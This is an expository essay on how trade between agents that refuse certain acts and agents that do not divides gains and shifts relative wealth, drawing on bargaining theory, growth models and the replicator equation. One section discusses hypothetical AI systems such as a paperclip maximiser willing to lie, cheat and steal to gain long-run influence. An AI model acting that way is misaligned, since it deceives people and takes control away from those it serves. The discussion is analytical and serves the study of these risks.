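# How trade between constrained and unconstrained agents divides the gains and changes their relative growth

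## Constrained and unconstrained agents, and the dispute over paying for forbidden acts

In trade between constrained and unconstrained agents, one party refuses to perform some act, whatever the benefit, and pays another party that is willing to perform it. For instance, people who would never slaughter an animal buy meat, and so pay slaughterhouses to do it. Both sides normally gain, since either could have turned the trade down, but they may gain at different rates, which changes their relative wealth. Over many purchases, a buyer that profits from each one may still end up with a smaller share of total wealth.

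Bargaining theory deals with the price of a forbidden act, while growth economics and evolutionary biology deal with what happens when one fortune or population grows faster than another. Moral philosophers have asked what it means to keep a rule about one's own conduct while wanting the result that breaking it would bring. A smaller and more speculative literature, mostly by people concerned with the very distant future, covers whether scrupulous values can withstand competition from unscrupulous ones.

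### The two agents and a running example

A constrained agent refuses to perform some act itself, whatever the benefit, but may buy the results. An unconstrained agent does not refuse, and can perform the act and sell the results. Either could be a person, firm, state or machine. The unconstrained agent need not be wicked, since most people may consider the act harmless.

The constrained agent wants someone else to perform an act that it considers too bad to perform itself, and moral philosophy has a name for a similar attitude. Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome, whereas consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes alone. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, an essay on what deontologists should want other people to do, describes a "quiet" deontologist, who wants the same outcome as a consequentialist but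 follows an overriding rule against dirtying one's own hands. A "robust" deontologist opposes the act whoever performs it, and so would never enter the market. The essay allows that quiet deontologists may have a duty not to assist in wrongdoing. Paying for an act looks much like assistance, so some of them would stay out too, and the constrained buyer must be one whose scruples are too weak to stop the purchase.

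Suppose a constrained buyer owns 900 units of wealth and an unconstrained seller owns 100. An act would be worth 30 to the buyer and would cost the seller 10 to perform. The buyer has the skill and equipment to perform the act itself for 16, but its constraint forbids it from doing so.

The surplus is what the act is worth to the buyer minus what it costs the seller, here 30 − 10 = 20. At a price P, the buyer gains 30 − P and the seller gains P − 10, so the price divides the surplus without changing its size.

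Each side's outside option, the best it can get without this deal, limits how far the price can move. If the seller has no other customer and the buyer has no other supplier, each gets nothing by walking away. The buyer will therefore pay at most 30, and the seller will accept no less than 10. These limits are their reservation prices.

Without the prohibition, the buyer could do the act itself for 16 and come out 14 ahead. Its outside option would be 14 instead of 0, and it would pay the seller at most 16. The prohibition affects the bargain only by raising the buyer's reservation price from 16 to 30, which lets the seller charge more. The value of the act and the seller's costs stay the same.

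A side's share is its fraction of the two sides' combined wealth. The seller's share, written p, starts at 100/1,000, or 10%, and the buyer's at 90%. If the two settle on a price of 20, halfway between their reservation prices, each gains 10.

### Is the buyer being exploited?

In an essay on why people who doubt that there are moral facts might still do ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes money pumps as sequences of actions that take an agent back to where it started, but with less money. The textbook victim has circular preferences: it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and it pays a penny for each exchange until it holds the fruit it began with. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay criticising arguments that rely on such cases, gives a more general test. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an alternative in some respect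 that the agent cares about and better in none. If an agent chooses a dominated strategy and someone else gains what it loses, that other party has exploited it.

A simple way to test whether one absolute prohibition exposes an agent to this treatment is to take a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, and add a single rule against ever killing anyone with their bare hands.

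Whether others can exploit a constrained agent depends on the kind of rule it follows. If the rule only removes an act from the agent's options, the agent resembles a utilitarian who is physically incapable of the act, and nobody can lead it through a losing cycle of trades if its preferences among the remaining options are consistent. An agent is much more vulnerable under a rule to minimise, at any cost, the probability that it will ever kill with its bare hands. A stranger can claim to have cursed the agent to kill this way tomorrow and offer to lift the curse for a fee. The agent gives the claim some tiny probability, and under its rule any reduction in that probability is worth any sum of money. This problem comes from attaching infinite weight to an outcome, and a utilitarian with no prohibitions and an unbounded scale of value has much the same problem. A rule that excluded only acts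 with, say, more than a 1% chance of a killing would protect the agent from the curse threat, though the cut-off would need its own defence. The constrained buyer in the running example has the first kind of rule, which removes one act from its options.

Even so, other agents can arguably exploit it by charging fees. An agent with a prohibition forgoes profit whenever the most profitable course would break its rule, so if money decides which agents survive and spread, selection works against it to that extent. Other agents can then offer to break the rule on its behalf for a fee. Each time the occasion arises, the agent pays and someone else does the killing. On this view, it hardly matters whether "money pump" is the right name. Money pumps are worrying because hostile agents can cheaply arrange situations in which their victim pays and the world ends up no different, and a trade in forbidden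 acts seems to give them the same opportunity.

Rivals can profit from a prohibition without charging the constrained agent anything. A company whose language model refuses to pose as a human being cannot sell its services to somebody running a fake grassroots campaign, and the campaigner will pay for a less restricted model. No money leaves the company, but a competitor's income grows. (The company may still come out ahead, if helping with fraud would have ruined its reputation.)

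A comparison with buying water counts against the fee argument. Someone with a rule against hauling water is more likely than the neighbours to pay for delivery, and the delivery firm earns money that it could not otherwise have earned. But the customer gets water, which they prefer to the money, and ends up better off than they could have been without a deal. A prohibition leaves an agent worse off than it would be with the forbidden option, but no worse off than if the option had never existed. For example, people cannot fly on their own, but we don't think airlines are pumping money out of them by selling flights.

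The water-delivery reply is right about the ordinary purchase by either essay's definition. The buyer who pays 20 gets something worth 30, so it does not return to where it started, and keeping its money and going without does not dominate paying.

The reply assumes, however, that the seller did not create the need for water, as a delivery firm would by poisoning the well. Suppose the seller damages something of the buyer's, so that the buyer will lose 30 unless somebody performs the forbidden act to repair it. The buyer pays 20 for the repair and ends up where it started, except that it has 880 instead of 900. This is a money pump in the full sense. A buyer with no prohibition would also lose money, because it would have to spend 16 on the repair or pay the seller up to that amount. The prohibition lets the seller extract up to 30 instead of 16. The fee argument is therefore strongest where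 sellers can create the need for their own services, and much weaker where the need comes from nature or third parties.

In the related case of extortion, a robber has less to fear from a victim he knows will never kill, just as an invader has less to fear from a country that has publicly sworn never to use its army. But the rule only has this effect if the robber knows about it, and a victim without rules will also pay, perhaps repeatedly, if he calculates that paying is better than dying. It is hard to say in general which victim makes the better target.

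The simple example also leaves out two things that might help a constrained agent. It might adopt a further rule against paying others to do what it will not do itself, and it might earn more from other business because people trust it.

### Better off than what?

The fee argument is about the buyer's position relative to the agents it pays, while the water-delivery reply is about whether the buyer gains, so they can both be right about the same purchase, as the running example shows.

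| | Buyer's wealth | Seller's wealth | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody performs the act | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| The buyer pays the seller 20 | 910 | 110 | 10.8% |
| The buyer has no prohibition and does the act for 16 | 914 | 100 | 9.9% |

The buyer is 10 better off buying than going without. The water-delivery reply relies only on this comparison, and any voluntary purchase by a well-informed buyer passes the same test as long as the seller did not create the need.

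The buyer ends with 910 if it buys, 4 less than the 914 it would have without the constraint. This gap is not proof of exploitation, though people sometimes take it as such. It results from holding a principle, since a person who cares about two things will get less of one than a person who cares about nothing else. The gap is also only in money, and an agent that sincerely refuses the act would not prefer the bottom row of the table. The gap can disappear at a lower price. At a price of 14, the buyer would have finished with 916, more than it could have made by doing the act itself, because the seller does the work more cheaply. But a buyer with no prohibition could also have accepted that price.

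A trade can make the buyer richer and still reduce its share of total wealth. At a price of 20, the buyer's wealth rises from 900 to 910, but its share falls from 90% to 89.2%. The total grows from 1,000 to 1,020, and the buyer receives half of that growth, less than the nine-tenths it would need to keep its share. If the buyer wants wealth, it would still lose by refusing the deal. A rival that cares about relative shares would also be pleased with the trade.

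These comparisons are easy to confuse because people use "better off" for all of them. Showing that a trade was voluntary and that both sides profited doesn't establish how they divided the gains, and the buyer may have been right to trade even if the seller is catching up.

### Why shares might matter

For many purposes, shares of wealth do not matter. A buyer that wants to live comfortably on its 910 has no reason to mind that the seller has 110. Shares begin to matter when the two sides compete for something that does not grow along with their wealth, such as a plot of land at auction, a majority of votes or victory in a war. They also matter to writers on the long-run future, who tend to care about which values will eventually direct most of the resources that anyone can reach.

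Carlsmith took up the question in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Much of the talk concerns the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). The assumption is that for any strategy one group could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of similar size with other values has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much. This influence is flexible, meaning that its holders can decide later how to use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Both need resources first, so the utilitarian can do everything the maximiser does until one of them makes paperclips and the other makes happy beings.

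If the assumption holds, each side's share tends to persist. Suppose the buyer's 900 is split among nine groups with 100 each, and every group copies whatever the seller does to get ahead. By symmetry, each group should expect the same result as the seller, so the values that began with 90% of the wealth should end with about 90% of the influence. A minority cannot always copy a majority in the same way, because some strategies work only at scale.

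The reason for focusing on shares is the view that the total available to be divided is more or less fixed. It depends mostly on facts about distant stars that no one alive can alter. Faster expansion into space would bring a few more stars within reach, but human decisions shift the timetable by decades, while astronomical events take many millions of years. Apart from causing or preventing extinction, present choices therefore mainly affect how much weight each set of values will carry when the total is divided. On this view, the 20 units of surplus in the running example matter little, and the lasting effect is the change in share from 90% to 89.2%.

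The assumption requires only that an equally good strategy be available from the start. It doesn't require imitating a rival move by move, which would fail in a duel because a gunman who waited to copy "shoot first" would be killed before he could fire. A prohibition can prevent an equally good strategy from being available. The nine groups know how to perform the forbidden act and could do it for 16 each time. They could also copy the seller's investments, thrift and hours of work. The only part of the seller's business they have ruled out for themselves is performing the act for a fee, and they are also the customers who pay that fee.

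Carlsmith lists deontological constraints among the ways the assumption could fail, because the paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when agents with good values are not. He separates this disadvantage from the difficulty of pointing an AI system at good values at all. The constraints are part of the values, so the disadvantage would remain even if engineers solved that problem completely. His list also includes strategies that cause suffering which only one side minds, the need to protect fragile human beings, and the speed gained by not stopping to reflect. He worries most about "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

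Carlsmith also separates failures of strategy-stealing from negative-sum competition, in which everyone ends up worse off than necessary. An arms race is a standard example, and the standard remedy is an agreement, which both parties have reason to want. Trade in forbidden acts is very different because both parties profit from it, so the buyer cannot expect help in stopping it from a seller whose share rises with every sale.

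In the talk, Carlsmith concludes that the assumption "may well be false in important ways", but he lists only possibilities. He gives prohibitions just a few sentences and does not estimate how much they disadvantage the agents bound by them. He also does not discuss paying others to do what one's own rules forbid, so his argument leaves open whether such payments reduce the disadvantage or increase it.

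It is also unclear how much a small loss of share would matter in the end. If owners can reliably defend what they hold, a buyer left with 89.2% of the wealth can expect about 89.2% of the future, and a single purchase has reduced its share by less than one percentage point. But if a strong party can overrun a weaker one, a shift that takes the seller's share past some threshold could leave the buyer with almost nothing. Carlsmith says he is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that war in space would favour the defender. One reader who replied to the talk put the chance that it would at perhaps 80%.

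## When a trade changes each side's share of the total

A side's share of the total rises whenever its wealth grows by a larger percentage than the other side's. In the running example, each side gains 10 at a price of 20. This raises the seller's share because the seller's wealth grows by 10% and the buyer's by only 1.1%.

### The share-neutral price

Let W stand for the two sides' combined wealth before the trade and S for the surplus. The seller starts with pW. It receives a fraction β of the surplus, its bargaining share, and the buyer receives the rest. If both sides keep everything they gain, the seller ends with pW + βS out of a new total of W + S. Subtracting the old share from the new one gives the change:

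change in the seller's share = S(β − p) / (W + S)

S and W are positive, so the direction of the change depends only on β − p. The seller's share of the wealth rises if its share of the surplus is larger than the share of the wealth it already holds. Shares stay fixed only when β equals p, meaning the price divides the surplus in proportion to existing wealth.

The share-neutral price leaves each side's share of the total unchanged. It equals the seller's cost plus a fraction p of the surplus, where p is the seller's share of the total before the trade. In this example, the price is 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. The buyer gains 18 on its 900 and the seller gains 2 on its 100, so both grow by 2%.

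| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Seller's fraction of the surplus (β) | Seller's share of wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 9.8% |
| 12 | 18 | 2 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10.8% |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 11.8% |

Only prices below the neutral price of 12 raise the buyer's share, and they make up a tenth of the range from 10 to 30 in which the two can strike a deal. The fraction of the range below the neutral price always equals the seller's share of the wealth. A poor seller that bargains even moderately well will therefore raise its share when it trades with a rich buyer.

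An equal split of the gains raises the smaller side's share of the total, whether that side is the buyer or the seller. If the buyer and the seller each owned 500, the neutral price would be 20 and an equal split would leave their shares unchanged. If the seller owned 900 and the buyer 100, the neutral price would be 28, and a price of 20 would reduce the seller's share from 90% to 89.2%. Some models of trade between large and small countries have a similar result.

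The buyer's prohibition therefore accounts for only part of the shift. A buyer without it would pay at most 16, and at that price the seller's share would still rise to 10.4%, compared with at most 11.8% under the prohibition.

These figures all assume that both sides reinvest their whole gain. If each side consumed half its gain, the neutral price would still be 12, but every other price would change the shares only about half as much. The neutral price would change if one side reinvested a larger fraction of its gain than the other.

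A share-neutral price is not necessarily fair. Economists call the fair division of a joint gain the surplus-sharing problem. Moulin (1988), in *Equal versus proportional sharing*, illustrates it with an orchestra that gives a single performance and has to divide the amount by which the receipts exceed what the musicians could have earned elsewhere. Suppose there are only two musicians, a star who gave up 900 to play and a beginner who gave up 100, and the concert brings in 1,020. Sharing the excess of 20 equally pays them 910 and 110, while sharing it proportionally pays them 918 and 102. Moulin treats this as a problem with no obvious answer. A buyer that insists on a price of 12 is asking for the proportional rule, which preserves any existing inequality.

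### Equal gains and equal growth

Theorists of international relations have long argued about a closely related worry. Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no world government protects them. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states considering a deal have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both will gain. If the gains are divided two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to harm the other. Grieco adds that a state can have this concern without wanting to come out ahead itself, as long as it fears that the other will.

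Grieco expressed this concern as a formula, which *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) restates and criticises. In this formula, a deal's value to a state is its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own, where k measures how sensitive the state is to such gaps. An equal split has no gap, so it looks harmless however large k is.

But the formula compares only the gains, not what each side started with. At a price of 20, the buyer in the running example stays exactly 800 ahead of the seller, while the ratio of their wealth falls from 9 to 1 to about 8.3 to 1. At a price of 12, the ratio stays at 9 to 1 and the buyer's lead grows to 816. The neutral price is therefore 20 for a buyer that cares about the lead and 12 for one that cares about the ratio. The lead matters to a bidder who wants money left over after outbidding a rival at auction, while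 the ratio matters if rivals divide territory or influence roughly in proportion to their strength.

Judging a deal by shares instead of by the gap in gains can reverse the verdict. Lieshout gives the example of a state that expects to gain 25 from a deal while its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it barely accepts. Measured by shares, the result depends on the state's size. The state receives 25 of the 85 units, or 29%, so its share of the pair's combined strength would rise if it held less than 29% before the deal, even though its partner gained more than twice as much.

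No price can increase both sides' shares of the total. According to the Open University's free course *China and the USA*, pursuing relative gains makes every interaction zero-sum, because each gain becomes a ratio. If China's economy grows faster than America's, China's relative gain is America's relative loss, even if both countries become richer.

### From one trade to many

A single purchase in the running example moves the seller's share by less than two percentage points at any price, but repeated purchases can move it much further. Suppose the two sides trade continuously, and each year's trade produces a surplus equal to a fraction σ of their combined wealth. Apart from this trade, both sides grow at the same rate, g.

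Each year the seller's wealth, pW, grows by gpW from its other business and by βσW from the trade. Dividing by pW gives the seller's growth rate:

g + σβ/p

Combined wealth grows by gW from other business and by σW from the trade, so its growth rate is:

g + σ

The seller's share is its own wealth divided by the total, and a fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom. The share therefore grows at the rate σβ/p − σ. The background growth g has cancelled out, because growth that is equal on both sides leaves shares alone. Multiplying by p turns this percentage rate into the change in the share itself, written dp/dt:

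dp/dt = σ(β − p)

The seller's share of total wealth rises when it is below the seller's share of the surplus, falls when it is above, and stays constant when the two are equal. If the seller always gets half the surplus, it will eventually own half the wealth. The buyer's initial nine-to-one advantage in wealth delays this result but doesn't change it.

The gap between p and β closes at the constant rate σ, so if the share starts at p₀, then after t years

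p = β + (p₀ − β)e^(−σt)

Half the gap between a side's share of the wealth and its share of the surplus closes in about 0.693/σ years, or 69 years at σ = 1% a year. At that rate, a seller that starts with 10% of the wealth and gets half of every surplus will have 30% after 69 years and 40% after 139.

The buyer gets richer throughout. With no background growth, combined wealth doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 over the first 69 years, and each side receives 500 of the increase. By then the buyer has 1,400, 56% more than it would have had without the trade, and the seller has 600, six times what it started with.

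The seller's share grows fastest at the beginning, when the seller is small. It rises by 0.4 percentage points in the first year, but by only 0.2 points a year once it has reached 30%. Lieshout argues that states worry less about unequal gains when one of them is much more powerful, and worry more as their power becomes more equal. If constrained buyers behave the same way, they will pay least attention to their relative position when it is declining fastest.

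The size of these effects depends on σ, and 1% is only an illustration. One purchase a year of the size in the running example would start at σ = 2%, which halves the gap in 35 years. If the forbidden act came up rarely and the surplus were 0.1% of combined wealth, halving the gap would take almost 700 years.

### A trade that stays the same size

A constant σ means the trade grows as fast as the two economies. Many purchases grow more slowly. A person who becomes twice as rich does not usually eat twice as much meat, and a buyer may need a forbidden act only once a year however wealthy it becomes.

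A standard variation on a simple model of how firms grow adds a fixed amount each period. Schweitzer (2019), in *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings*, starts from Robert Gibrat's 1931 rule that a firm's growth is proportional to its size, then adds an amount that can be the same in every period. In the running example, suppose both sides grow by 5% per period from other business and the yearly purchase, at a price of 20, adds 10 to each. After one period the seller has 105 + 10 = 115 and the buyer has 945 + 10 = 955.

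The seller's share rises but levels off near 21%. An income of 10 per period, reinvested at 5%, has the same long-run effect as an extra 10/0.05 = 200 at the start. The long-run shares are therefore the same as if the seller had begun with 300 and the buyer with 1,100, which gives the seller 300 out of 1,400, or 21.4%.

The growing trade in the following table also starts with a surplus of 20, but it stays at 2% of combined wealth. Both columns assume an equal split and 5% background growth.

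| Periods | Seller's share, fixed trade | Seller's share, growing trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 20.7% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 21.4% | 43.9% |
| Eventually | 21.4% | 50.0% |

After ten periods the two paths differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell from early results which path a buyer was on. A better test is whether the buyer's spending on forbidden acts keeps up with its income.

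When the trade is fixed in size, rapid background growth protects the buyer's share, because the trade becomes an ever smaller part of both economies. If background growth were 1% instead of 5%, the seller's share would level off at 36.7%. With no background growth, each side would add 10 every period and the shares would slowly approach 50%.

### Changes in level and differences in growth

A one-off purchase at a price of 20 raises the seller's share of the total to 10.8%. If both sides then grow at the same rate, the share stays at 10.8%, so the trade has changed only the level of the share. A fixed trade also changes only the level in the end, but it takes many periods.

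A lasting difference in growth rates has no such limit. If the seller's wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than the buyer's, for whatever reason, the ratio between them would double every 69 years. A seller that started with 10% of the total would have 18% after 69 years, half after about 220 and 90% after about 440, and its share would continue towards 100%.

Biologists describe this process with the replicator equation, also known as the selection equation. If a type makes up a fraction y of a population and grows at the rate a, and the average growth rate of the whole population is ā, then

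dy/dt = y(a − ā)

A type's share of the total grows only if its growth rate exceeds the average. *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations*, a paper in mathematical biology, derives the equation for changes in share by letting each type grow exponentially and then converting the numbers into fractions of the total. A type's share can fall even while the type itself grows. Schweitzer notes that the average rises as slower types lose share, so a type that was once above average can later fall below it. If every type's growth rate stays constant, the share of the fastest-growing type approaches 100% in the long run.

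The equation for repeated trade is a special case of the replicator equation. If we leave out background growth, the seller grows at σβ/p and the average growth rate is σ, so the replicator equation again gives σ(β − p). Unlike in an ordinary takeover, the seller's growth rate falls as its share rises. With σ at 1% and an equal split, the trade at first adds 5% a year to the seller's wealth and 0.6% to the buyer's. By the time each owns half the total, it adds 1% a year to both.

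### Where the simple model could fail

The replicator equation is just arithmetic when it uses the rates at which each type actually grows. It becomes a substantial claim when someone assumes that those rates come entirely from one kind of interaction. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, criticise biologists for often making this assumption. They show that the usual predictions can fail if the types would grow at different rates even without the interaction.

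One example is yeast that produces invertase, an enzyme that breaks table sugar down into glucose. Making the enzyme uses resources, and 99% of the glucose drifts away to other cells, including cells that make no enzyme. In laboratory experiments, the two kinds of yeast coexisted, although researchers who thought of the producers as cooperators and the others as free-riders had expected the free-riders to take over. An important reason was that the producers kept 1% of the glucose, which gave them a growth advantage when they were rare and sugar was the only food.

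The trade model makes the same sort of assumption by giving both sides the same background growth g. Suppose instead that the buyer's other business grows d percentage points a year faster than the seller's. The change in the seller's share becomes

dp/dt = σ(β − p) − d × p(1 − p)

With σ at 1%, an equal split and d at one percentage point, the seller's share settles at about 29% instead of 50%. To keep that share at its original 10%, the buyer would need an advantage of 4.4 percentage points a year, which is large when the seller is otherwise just as competent.

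The assumption that σ depends on combined wealth also becomes implausible when the seller is tiny. A seller with one unit of wealth out of 1,000 would earn 5 units in its first year from a trade with a surplus of 10, but it might lack the staff or equipment to do that much work, which could limit the trade until it grew. The model also keeps β constant, though a richer seller may be able to hold out for better prices.

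The smooth equations also leave out chance. Schweitzer points out that when growth rates vary at random, nobody can tell in advance who will end up largest, and wealth that grows on average can still dwindle to nothing. Wealth that doubles in good years and falls by 60% in equally common bad years grows by 20% in the average year, but one good year and one bad year together leave only 80% of it. Adding a small fixed amount each period prevents the slide to zero. Regular fees could therefore change each side's share by keeping alive a seller that would otherwise have died out.

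Wealth is also an imperfect measure of rivalry, since a state need not spend its whole gain from trade on its military (Morrow 1997).

Finally, the model has only two parties. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that concern about relative gains can impede cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors. Adding a third party to the running example shows one reason. Suppose an outsider owns 1,000 and takes no part in the trade, so that the buyer starts with 45% of all wealth and the seller with 5%. After a purchase at a price of 20, the seller has 5.4%, the buyer has 45.05%, and the outsider's share has fallen from 50% to 49.5%. The buyer's wealth has fallen relative to the seller's but risen relative to the outsider's. If the buyer had refused to trade and the seller had found another customer, the buyer's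 wealth would have fallen relative to both.

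## How one buyer and one seller settle the price

The running example has so far used a price of 20, halfway between the two reservation prices of 10 and 30. Two well-known theories of bargaining both give this price when the buyer refuses to do the act itself and the two sides are equally patient. They give different prices for the same buyer without the prohibition, so they also give different values for the premium, the extra amount a buyer pays because it will not do the act itself.

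### What the prohibition removes

A buyer will pay at most the worth of the act minus the net worth of its best alternative. For an able buyer, which has the same skills as the prohibited buyer but no prohibition, the act is worth 30 and the best alternative is worth 14, so the limit is 30 − 14 = 16. The prohibited buyer's limit rises to 30 only if it has no other alternative.

Many buyers who rule out one option have a permitted substitute. People who won't slaughter an animal, for example, can cook beans. If the substitute is worth a net 12 to the buyer, its reservation price is 30 − 12 = 18, only 2 more than the able buyer's. If the substitute is worth 14 or more, the rule does not affect the price. A prohibition therefore weakens a buyer's position only by the amount that the best forbidden option exceeds the best permitted one, so two buyers with the same rule can be in very different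 positions.

### Splitting the difference

A reservation price is only a limit, and for a long time economists thought that the price within the limits depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few assumptions about rational bargainers are enough to pick out a single deal. He measured each side's gain from what it would have if the two did not cooperate, and he made three main assumptions about the deal they reach:

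- No other available deal would be better for both.
- If the two would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.

Nash also treated the units for measuring each person's satisfaction as arbitrary, so doubling one side's numbers does not change the deal. He proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

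The proof rescales the units so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains adding up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the first one would produce a larger product. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the highest possible total is 2. In that larger set, the two sides are in equal positions and waste nothing, so each gains 1. The original set is a shorter list that still contains this deal, so by the assumption about shorter lists, the two would choose it there too.

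In the running example, let d stand for the net worth of the buyer's best alternative. The buyer's gain over that alternative is 30 − P − d and the seller's gain is P − 10, so the price maximises

(30 − P − d)(P − 10)

The maximum lies halfway between the two reservation prices, at P = 20 − d/2. A buyer that refuses the act and has no substitute has d = 0 and pays 20, while an able buyer has d = 14 and pays 13. The first buyer therefore pays a premium of 7, half the value of the option that the prohibition removed.

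The two sides gain the same amount of money because money is worth about the same to each of them over this range. Without money, the gains can look unequal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their possessions, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack 5, each in his own arbitrary units.

Rasmusen, who reaches an even split with a different model, gives an intuition for why the seller would not hold out for more: whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. A seller who insists on a price of 28 risks a gain of 18 to take the last few units from a buyer who would lose only 2.

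### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's argument leaves out the haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, included it by letting two bargainers take turns making offers for as long as they like. Both lose by delay, and neither believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out when the time came.

Suppose the buyer and the seller take turns making one offer a week, and a gain that comes a week later is worth only 90% as much to either of them. The seller makes the first offer. If the buyer refuses, it makes the next offer and would keep a fraction x of the surplus, which is worth 0.9x to it today. The seller must therefore offer the buyer 0.9x now, and has no reason to offer more. Both sides are in the same position when they make an offer, so the seller also keeps x. This gives x = 1 − 0.9x, so x is about 52.6% and the price is 20.5. If the buyer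 had made the first offer, the price would have been 19.5. As the time between offers gets shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the price approaches 20.

When the sides are not equally patient, the more patient one gets more. With very rapid offers, the seller's bargaining share is

β = r_B / (r_B + r_S)

where r_B and r_S are the rates at which the buyer and the seller discount future gains. A buyer twice as impatient as the seller leaves it with two-thirds of the surplus, at a price of 23.3. The formula also shows how hard it is for a rich buyer to reach the share-neutral price. At a price of 12 the seller gets only a tenth of the surplus, so it would have to be nine times as impatient as the buyer.

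The result depends on the kind of cost that delay imposes. If each side instead pays a fixed sum for every week of talks, Rubinstein found that the side with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference. The price in the example would be close to 10 or to 30. Real bargainers are less ruthless than those in the model. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave its subjects unequal discount rates, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome, and that people tended to refuse unfair offers.

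### When the option to leave matters

Rubinstein's model and Nash's solution give the same price for the refusing buyer, and a general result explains why. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that as the pressure to agree becomes very small, the outcome of alternating offers approaches a Nash solution. But the two agree only if we put the right fallback into Nash's formula, and the right fallback for an able buyer is not obvious.

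An able buyer can walk away from the haggling and do the act itself, for a gain of 14. An even split, at a price of 20, would give it only 10, so its threat to leave is believable, and the seller has to lower the price to 16 to match the 14. The seller has no reason to go lower, since the buyer already does as well by staying as by leaving. If the buyer's best alternative is worth only 8, the seller can ignore the threat, because the buyer would rather take 10 than leave with 8, and the price stays at 20.

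This is the outside-option principle. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) states that an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining without it. If it is worth more, its owner gets exactly that value and the other side takes the rest. The premium for the refusing buyer is then 20 − 16 = 4 instead of 7.

| Buyer's best alternative | Net worth | Reservation price | Price halfway between reservation prices | Price under the outside-option principle |
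|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the act itself | 14 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| A good permitted substitute | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| A poor permitted substitute | 8 | 22 | 16 | 20 |
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

With the good substitute, the premium is small on either view, at 1 or 2. The poor substitute is worth 4 to the buyer if buyer and seller split the difference, and nothing under the outside-option principle. The able buyer's skill also matters. If doing the act itself would cost it 22 instead of 16, its own alternative would be worth 8, and under the outside-option principle the prohibition would cost it nothing.

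The expected price depends on what happens while the two sides disagree. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues separate three ways talks can fail: a party chooses to leave, an outside event ends the talks, or the talks drag on. The outside-option principle suits a one-off purchase with no deadline, where the buyer can leave at any time. If the main risk is instead that an outside event will end the talks, such as the seller taking another job, each side's fallback in Nash's formula is what it would have after the breakdown. After a breakdown, an able buyer would do the act itself and have 14, so the price is 13.

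The price is also 13 when the act is a regular service that the able buyer can keep doing itself during the talks. The survey gives the example of a strike, where each side's fallback in the wage dispute is what it earns while the strike lasts. An able buyer that needs the act every week gains 14 a week while the two disagree, so it is in no hurry to settle, whereas a refusing buyer gains nothing in that time. The larger premium of 7 therefore fits long-term supply contracts better than single purchases.

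Small changes to the rules can upset these results. In the haggling above, the buyer always hears one more offer before it leaves. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) calls this kind of market a bazaar and contrasts it with a "high-tech market", where the side making an offer can also quit as soon as the other refuses it. In theory, whoever makes the first offer has much more power in the high-tech market. A seller who could credibly threaten to quit might get close to 30 from a refusing buyer but no more than 16 from an able one.

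### What people do in the laboratory

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the outside-option principle performed well against the conventional method of using the option as the fallback in Nash's formula. This result favours the smaller premium of 4 when a buyer is free to leave.

In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10, with each subject receiving a fallback payment if the pair failed to agree. Before each bargain, the subjects spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their own fallback. Half the subjects had a harder version of the task, so the fallbacks were usually unequal. In some pairs, both subjects then made a single demand at the same time, and received only their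 fallbacks if the demands totalled more than £10. Other pairs had two minutes to exchange as many proposals as they liked.

In theory, an extra £1 in a person's fallback should raise what they get by 50p, and an extra £1 in the other person's fallback should lower it by 50p. Subjects who made single demands responded far less than this. Those who could exchange proposals responded more strongly, but still less than predicted, except when one person's fallback was above £5. An equal division of the £10 would then have given that person less than their fallback, and subjects who could exchange proposals responded almost as much as predicted.

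Anbarci and Feltovich attribute the weak response to bargainers being drawn to a 50–50 split. The outside-option principle also predicts that poor fallbacks will not matter, but it does not explain this result well because it assumes the two sides can keep haggling, and the response was weakest in the version with no haggling.

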